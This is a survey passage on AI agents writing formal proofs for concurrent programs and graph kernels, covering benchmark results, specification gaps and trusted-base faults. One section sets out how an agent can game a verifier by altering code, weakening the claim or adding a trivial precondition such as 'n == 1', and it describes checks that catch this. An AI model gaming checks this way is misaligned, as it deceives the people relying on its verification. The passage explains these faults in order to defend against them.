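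### Proofs about atomic operations

Most tensor kernels give each thread its own part of the output, which keeps the permissions simple. Programs whose threads update the same data need invariants for their atomic operations, and *VerusWeave* tests whether AI agents can write the proofs for such programs. Ribeiro and colleagues took verified concurrent Rust code from four projects, including a memory allocator, locks and queues, and deleted parts of the proofs to create 75 small tasks and 17 larger ones. Each small task has one gap, or occasionally a few similar ones. Each larger task is a whole module with all the selected proofs missing.

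Ribeiro and colleagues tested four agent programs with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and allowed 20 minutes per task. The agents completed 56 to 64 of the 75 small tasks (75–85%), but only five to eight of the 17 modules (29–47%). The researchers suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one.

Most of the drop would occur even if the repairs were easy to coordinate, because a module fails if even one gap stays open. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of filling each gap, independently of the others. It would then succeed on a module with two gaps 64% of the time, and on one with eight gaps 17% of the time. Given the number of gaps in each of the 17 modules, the expected success rate is about 43%, which is within the observed range. The agents also had to fit all the repairs into the same 20 minutes.

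All seven of the small tasks that no agent solved involved atomic operations, and none involved the more abstract proofs that a step of the protocol preserves its invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run in two of the agent programs, later solved five of the seven, so the failures were due to the earlier model as much as the method. Models stronger than either were already available. However, the original proofs are public, and the models may have been trained on them.

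Experts had also already designed each program's proof, and the agents only filled in missing parts. A new graph program would not come with a proof design.

### Keeping the program and the claim fixed

An agent that has to obtain a verdict of "verified" can cheat in three ways. It can change the program, weaken the claim or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. Suppose an agent had to prove that the plain-access BFS has no data race. It could write this precondition:

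```
requires  n == 1
```

If the precondition allows only one vertex, there is one thread and no race, so the proof succeeds, but the claim it proves is useless. KernelArmor's integrity check wouldn't catch this, because a precondition is an annotation and the check compares only code. KernelArmor relies instead on giving the model the CPU code as context and telling it to handle every input that code accepts. This steers the model towards reasonable preconditions but doesn't stop it from writing unreasonable ones.

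VerusWeave is stricter because the agent starts with an existing specification and may not change it or the program. After each attempt, Ribeiro and colleagues run Verus on the result in a fresh copy of the test environment. They also run Lynette, a separate program that compares the new file with the original to look for forbidden changes. They block web searches during the task and inspect the session logs, because an agent could otherwise copy the published proof.

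This protection depends on someone writing the contract in advance. For an optimiser, it is natural to write one contract for the task, such as the BFS specification in the first section, and require every candidate to satisfy it. The agent can then choose the loop invariants freely, since a bad invariant can only make the proof fail.

Some AI-written proofs are about a separate model of the program, which may not match the real code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a software library in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that such a proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the Lean version leaves out a shared variable, its proof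 can succeed while the real code still has a race on that variable. Annotating the code itself, as KernelArmor and VerusWeave do, avoids this mismatch.

### A multicore kernel in 102 days

The largest concurrent program in these experiments is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly that were not designed with verification in mind. The kernel runs on several processor cores and uses many separate locks, along with some shared flags that no lock protects.

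The proof, written in Rocq and Iris, is about the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Its memory model allows cores to delay their writes and read old values, so it covers effects such as the double zero in the store-buffering example. Among other things, the proof shows that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds for every interleaving of the cores, but it doesn't guarantee that the system ever prints anything.

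The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. Chen and colleagues had needed about one and a half person-years to verify their kernel of similar size in Verus, though the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The length matters less than it would for a handwritten proof, because Rocq checks the lines and nobody has to read them.

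Kaashoek and Zeldovich still laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The experiment therefore shows what two experts in verified systems can do with AI agents. Agents working alone on a program they had never seen could be expected to do much less.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

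For sequential code, AI systems have produced proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to patch the code before the proof could succeed.

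The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated inputs to a library. The libraries already had these tests because they all belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB, rather than only generated ones, and show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

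This is a big step up from fuzzing, which can try almost none of the about 10^2466 possible values of a one-kilobyte input. It also avoids the temptation to weaken the claim, since the test program already defines what must not crash. But the proof covers only the parts of the library that the test program can reach, and the library can produce a wrong output without crashing.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) covers 239 test programs, an average of about 750,000 lines of proof each, which gives an idea of the computing effort. Proofs this long would be impractical without automation. But their length is a poor guide to what a proof about source code would need, because a proof about machine code has to account for every instruction.

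The theorems apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux. Most servers and PCs use x86 processors, which run different machine code. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The project combined language models with guidance from human experts.

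Anthropic's test programs are single-threaded, so the proofs did not have to account for other threads changing memory. Fuzz tests for parallel libraries could supply specifications in the same way, but the theorem would have to cover every thread schedule as well as every input.

### Proving that a race exists

A model can also write a proof that a program is wrong. To address false bug reports from language models, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) propose in *Mizzle* that an agent reporting a race must also supply a Rocq proof that the race can happen. Such a proof would provide the guarantee that the model verdicts in the section on static analysis lacked.

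To prove a program safe, one has to account for every interleaving, but to prove that it has a race, one is enough. The proof moves the threads forward in an order that the agent chooses. It ends when two threads are both about to make conflicting accesses, at least one of them non-atomic. For the double assignment to `updated`, the agent would proceed as follows:

1. Run the main program until it has started both threads.
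2. Run the first thread until it is about to write `updated`, and pause it there.
3. Run the second thread until it is about to write `updated`.

Both plain writes are now ready to run and nothing orders them, so the race is real. Moine and colleagues proved in Rocq that this method certifies only races that exist in their model of the language, and that every race in the model has a proof.

Moine and colleagues tested it on 34 short programs from DataRaceBench, which they had translated from C and C++ into OCaml. Claude Opus 5.5 was told that every program had a race, but not where, and was instructed not to restate or weaken the theorem. It found and proved the race in all three attempts at each program, at an average cost of $0.43 and in about a minute. The researchers then checked by hand that the theorems were unchanged and that the proofs added no axioms.

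By comparison, ThreadSanitizer reported races in 31 of the 34 programs when each was run 100 times. It flagged two of the 31 in fewer than 5% of their runs, and one of those two writes through an array of positions, like the `out[p[i]]` example. With five runs of such a program, ThreadSanitizer would have at least a 77% chance of missing the race.

ThreadSanitizer never reported one race between two neighbouring iterations of a parallel loop. The library groups neighbouring iterations and runs each group on one thread, so the race didn't occur with the default group size. The proof treats every iteration as a separate thread, and therefore shows that the program is wrong for some group sizes, which a user might choose for speed.

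Moine and colleagues also asked the agent to look for unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures, and it found and proved two. In one, a function that counts the entries in a table could return the wrong number while other threads were changing the table. Even in a program written to provoke it, the error appeared in about one run in 20,000, so a thousand runs would miss it 95% of the time.

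Mizzle doesn't handle relaxed memory and works only for part of OCaml. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the program is safe. Still, a version for GPU code could help in a gated search. KernelArmor's loop rejects any new best kernel it can't decide about, and a proved race would at least confirm that a rejection was correct.

### What carries over to graph code

None of these experiments attempted a parallel graph search, so what they imply for one has to come from comparing the code.

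The checks on arithmetic apply almost unchanged. If BFS stores the position `k` on line 6 as a signed 32-bit number, `k` overflows on a graph with more than about 2.1 billion edges. An edge list of that length, stored as four-byte numbers, occupies 8.6 GB, which is realistic for a large graph. A test on ten million vertices would probably miss the overflow, but a verifier that treats the sizes as unknown would report it.

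The rule that a kernel must be safe on every input its CPU code accepts also suits graph code. ParEVO's minimum spanning forest program relied on its edges being valid but did not check them. Under the rule, the optimiser would have to either add a pass that rejects invalid edges or restore the bounds checks. Either change would let the proof succeed, and the optimiser could choose the faster one.

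KernelArmor already handles one common way of building a worklist, in which threads use an atomic counter to claim places in a shared array:

```
i = atomic_add(size, 1)
queue[i] = n
```

The atomic operation returns the counter's old value, so no two threads receive the same `i`, and each has full permission for its own slot in the array. The proof must also show that `i` stays within the array. If the array has one slot per vertex and several threads can add the same vertex, this part of the proof fails because the code has a real bug.

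The distances are harder to prove correct. Any thread may update `dist[n]`, so the proof needs an invariant around each atomic operation, and the agents in VerusWeave failed most often on these invariants. Fast GPU graph programs also use relaxed atomics, which the proof has to model correctly. The argument for BFS is short enough that a strong model might well prove the ten-line version, but the results so far don't show how often one would succeed on a heavily tuned version.

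The slowdown from repairs is also likely to vary more. Using 64-bit arithmetic barely slows a tensor kernel. Repairing a graph program may require replacing plain accesses with atomic ones, which can slow it considerably, as in the connected components program that Liu and colleagues timed.

For BFS, an optimiser could ask the model to prove only memory safety and race freedom, and use the three-condition check from the section on testing for the distances. That check is unreliable after a stray write or a data race, but the proof rules out both. The proof wouldn't need definitions of routes or lemmas about shortest paths, and every candidate could use the same safety contract. The optimiser would still need a time limit to catch candidates that never stop, because neither the proof nor the check covers termination.

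## What a checked proof leaves open

A proof shows that a particular claim is true of a particular model of the program, so its value depends on whether the claim is strong enough and whether the model matches the real program. For example, a verifier can prove that a BFS is memory-safe and race-free even if it only sets every distance to `INF` and stops. The three-condition check would reject its answers, but the proof alone would not reveal that they are wrong.

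### Adding one postcondition after another

In the table below, each new postcondition excludes the wrong program in the row above, but lets another one through:

| Postcondition added | Wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| None beyond memory safety and race freedom | Sets every distance to `INF` |
| The source has distance 0 | Sets the source to 0 and everything else to `INF` |
| No edge leads from a finite distance to one more than 1 higher | Sets every distance to 0 |
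| Every other vertex with a finite distance has an incoming edge from a vertex exactly 1 nearer | Deletes all the edges, then sets the source to 0 and everything else to `INF` |
| The graph is the same as at the start | Runs forever |

The program that deletes the edges passes because the earlier postconditions describe the graph as it is when the program ends. A contract that gives the program only a fraction of the permission for `start` and `edges` prevents this, because the program can then read them but not change them. Ruling out the last program requires a separate proof that BFS terminates.

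The verifier reports success for every row, so its verdict doesn't show whether a postcondition is missing. The nine wrong programs that passed CONCUR's model checker had the same problem.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of a service on several servers. A network can deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's servers ignored duplicates, but the specification did not require them to. The researchers turned this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, even though a single request to add 1 to a counter could now take effect several times. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not cover duplicates.

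Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require whatever the change removed. For BFS, a developer could delete line 10, which sets `updated` to true. The program would then stop after one pass and usually leave distant vertices at `INF`. If the proof still succeeds after that change, it establishes nothing useful about distances.

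### Preconditions that no graph satisfies

A specification can also be empty. Suppose a programmer writes these preconditions for BFS on a graph with `n` vertices:

```
requires  start[n] == length of edges
requires  start[v] < length of edges, for every v from 0 to n
```

The second line contradicts the first when `v` is `n`, although it looks like a sensible bounds check, so no graph satisfies both. The VerCors tutorial warns that the tool can prove any postcondition from a contradictory precondition. For example, it could prove that BFS sets every distance to 17, because no graph meets the precondition and so none can be a counterexample.

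A simple defence is to verify a caller as well, such as a few lines of code that build the five-vertex graph and call BFS on it. The verifier then has to prove the precondition at the call, which it can't do because 5 is not less than 5. The same caller would expose the precondition `n == 1` from the previous section. A successful check shows only that the contract allows this one graph, so callers for awkward cases, such as a graph with no edges, are also worth adding.

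### Differences between the model and the machine

Even a complete specification is about a model of the program. Suppose two threads use flags to keep each other away from a shared counter, and both flags start at zero:

| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | `y = 1` |
| if `y == 0`, update `count` | if `x == 0`, update `count` |

The flags follow the store-buffering pattern from the first section. A proof that assumes sequential consistency succeeds, because at most one of the two reads can then return zero. That assumption is correct if the program uses sequentially consistent atomics, and the proof then holds. If it uses relaxed atomics, both reads can return zero, so both threads could update `count` at once, causing a data race despite the proof.

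Integers cause a similar problem. As the section on sanitisers mentioned, `INF + 1` overflows if `INF` is the largest number that the program can store. If the model has unbounded integers, the result is larger than every distance, so the comparison on line 8 fails and the thread correctly does nothing. In signed 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, the result is −2,147,483,648. In the first pass, the thread for vertex 1 may write this to `dist[3]`, and no later pass can raise it. (In C++, the overflow is undefined behaviour.)

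Whether a proof exposes this fault depends on the verifier's settings. The documentation for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, describes three ways to treat integers: they can wrap around, wrap around with a possible overflow reported as an error, or be unbounded. Only unbounded integers would let a proof of the BFS distances succeed. According to Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow*, Verus rejects even a function that just returns `x + y` until the programmer rules out overflow, for example by requiring both numbers to be below a million.

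### What the proof takes on trust

A proof also relies on a compiler, libraries and the verification tool. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiler. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used Lean's `native_decide` command, which settles a claim by running compiled code, to prove that the same slice was both empty and not empty. Any claim can be proved from that contradiction.

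The fault lay outside Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom from `native_decide`. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check its list of assumptions.

In another case, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved that decompression restores the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then tested it with 105 million fuzzing runs. These found no memory error in the verified code, but they found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime library, on which every Lean program depends. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size of each requested array. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime sets aside 23 bytes and may then read far more data into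 them. The runs also found a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for such faults systematically. They spent more than eight months reviewing and testing IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot could lose data |
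| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's missing rule on duplicates |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool could pass any program |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The build tool read only the verifier's first message and missed the second, which reported that the prover had crashed, so it accepted even a program that asserted `false`. To catch this, a developer can check that the tool rejects a program that must fail before trusting its reports of success.

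One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from a wrong assumption about a library. If a message was too large to send, an OCaml library function kept the first part and could join it to a later message, which the library's documentation did not mention. As a result, Chapar's servers might store data that no client had sent. KernelArmor's assumption that cuBLAS meets its contracts carries a similar risk.

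Another of the 11 caused a crash in code generated from a proof. A recursive function in Verdi ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a runtime fault because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use. A recursive depth-first search could fail in the same way on a graph with a very long path.

The three verified systems had no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Developers confirmed 12 such bugs in four unverified systems within a year, although Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts directly. The study is less informative about parallel code, because none of the verified systems used several threads with shared memory. Anthropic's library proofs were also for single-threaded programs.

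Later cases in cryptography are less clear-cut. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. All but four were in unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* had described earlier bugs in libcrux, one in a fallback for certain processors and one in an unverified wrapper. It also said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

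### When an AI writes the model

In the cases above, experts usually designed the model and the specification. An AI system can now write both, and someone then has to check that they match the code and what its users want.

In *CIR+CVN*, Zhang and Liu (2026) use a language model to turn a description of a concurrent program into a simplified model that lists the threads, locks and shared variables. Each lock and variable has a unique name, so the checker doesn't have to work out which names refer to the same object. The checker, a conventional program, then explores every state of the simplified model and reports deadlocks and lost signals, which the language model tries to repair.

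The language model writes the source code separately, from the same description, and the code only has to pass the Rust compiler's checks. Suppose both threads in the verified model take lock A and then lock B, but one thread in the source code takes them in the opposite order. The verified model has no deadlock and the compiler accepts the code, but the real program can still hang. Zhang and Liu state that they verify the model rather than the source code.

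Their experiment suggests that this mismatch could happen in practice. Five language models had to model six descriptions of faulty systems, and 26 of the 29 valid models contained the expected fault. In the other three, the language model wrote a correct version instead, for example by making all the threads take the locks in the same order. Zhang and Liu call this harmless because the resulting model is correct, but it is harmless only if the source code contains the same correction.

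A repair can also remove a fault by removing something the program needs. For instance, deleting every signal between threads prevents lost signals. Zhang and Liu therefore check that the repaired model can still reach certain goals, such as every thread finishing. Two of the 24 repaired models passed every other check but failed this one. The test cases were small, with at most 218 states each, so these rates may not apply to larger programs.

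In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus collect further examples. One team asked Claude for a model of etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

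An AI system can also create an impossible precondition by accident. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that had to translate a wrong calculation into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). It declared `x` to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean can prove the false statement. Having another language model review the specification helps only partly. In a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, language model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

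Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that experts must check these steps. Their figures, however, come from other teams' research. They recommend translating code into a model mechanically, with a verified or tested translator, as their firm does in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. This is more predictable than using a language model, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate translation. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) reports differences between Rust code and the model that a mechanical translator produced from it.

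An easier safeguard is to run the program and the model on the same generated inputs and compare the results. For parallel code, this checks only the interleavings that occur in those runs.

### A slow program as the specification

Advocates of proof reply that reviewing a specification is much easier than reviewing the code. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) describes seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. If a computer checks a proof, people can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions.

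Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a specification is easier to write than an optimised program, and that a slow program can serve as the specification if it is obviously correct. A person and an AI system write the slow program together, then the AI system writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. The check can rely on a small kernel. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura adds that several independent programs can check Lean proofs, and that two of these programs have themselves been verified.

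The main theorem about lean-zip is short enough to review in a minute. It states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that AI agents later optimised lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust version, though other libraries were faster still.

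De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". As the previous section showed, this holds only if someone other than the agent fixes the claim in advance. *The Specification Spectrum* raises another objection, that proving a system fully correct first requires a flawless and complete specification, which is hard to write for a messy real-world system. Many graph problems are better suited to proof because they have short mathematical definitions. A slow program for BFS needs only four lines:

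```
dist[source] = 0, and every other distance is INF
repeat n times:
    for every edge u -> v:
        dist[v] = min(dist[v], dist[u] + 1)
```

On a graph with ten million vertices and 100 million edges, the slow program would take 10^15 updates, or about 12 days at a billion per second. But proving that the two programs agree doesn't require running either. A developer can still run the slow one on small graphs to confirm that it does what people expect. The method suits BFS distances, shortest-path lengths and triangle counts, because each has only one right answer for a given graph.

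Some graph problems have several valid outputs for the same input. One is finding the tree of parents in the Graph 500 benchmark, and another is finding a maximal independent set. In a path of three vertices, the middle vertex alone is a maximal independent set, and so are the two end vertices together. For such problems, a proof that a fast program always gives the same output as one particular slow program would fail, even if every output of the fast program is valid.

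The specification can instead list the conditions for a valid output. For a maximal independent set, no two chosen vertices may be neighbours, and every other vertex must have a chosen neighbour. If the programmer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns the empty set will still meet the specification.

Alternatively, the slow program can make arbitrary choices, such as going through the vertices in any order and adding each one that has no neighbour in the set so far. The fast program is correct if the slow program could produce each of its outputs. This test works for independent sets because every maximal set can be produced by some order. It can be too strict for graph colouring, where a slow program that always picks the lowest available colour never produces some valid colourings. In a graph of two joined vertices, it uses colours 1 and 2, so a fast program that used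 1 and 3 would fail the test. Whether that program is wrong depends on whether its users care how many colours it uses, and whoever writes the specification has to decide that before anyone attempts a proof.
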